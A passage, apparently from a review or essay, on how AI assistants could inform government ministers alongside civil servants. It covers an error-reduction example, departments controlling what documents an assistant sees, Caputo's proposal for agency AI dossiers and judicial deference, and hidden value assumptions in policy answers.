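In the bridge example, suppose an unbiased assistant using only published information can do as well as the poorly informed ally, who cut the minister's typical error from 18 million marks to 14 million. If the minister keeps the official and listens to both, his typical error falls to about 12 million, because the official can still credibly narrow the range a little. The assistant knows far less than the official, but it helps because its knowledge does not come from him.

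That independence is easy to lose. An assistant can supply specialist knowledge, as the retired railway engineer did, but like him it can't see an inspection report that the ministry keeps to itself. If the minister gives it only the department's summary, even its best reasoning will be limited to what the department chose to include. He does better if he can order the whole file and have the assistant read it, since ministers' lack of time to read was one of the officials' great advantages. But if the department runs the assistant as an in-house tool, officials may decide which documents it can search and what instructions it follows.

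Caputo proposes that agencies keep a dossier on each AI system they use, recording its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions, so that their use of AI can be reviewed. Under the proposal, courts would defer to agencies that had properly audited their systems. The dossiers would give judges specific records to examine, but they could also become more documents that nobody has time to read.

Caputo expects AI to help most with routine decisions, such as whether an applicant qualifies for a benefit, and less with technical rules where the science is uncertain. He sees the greatest danger in choices between conflicting values, where a system may present a political decision as a calculation. A minister who asks an assistant how to cut the cost of rural railways can get useful figures for every line. If the minister asks which lines to close, the answer will depend on how much a village's only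 train is worth, and it may include an assumption about this that isn't stated.
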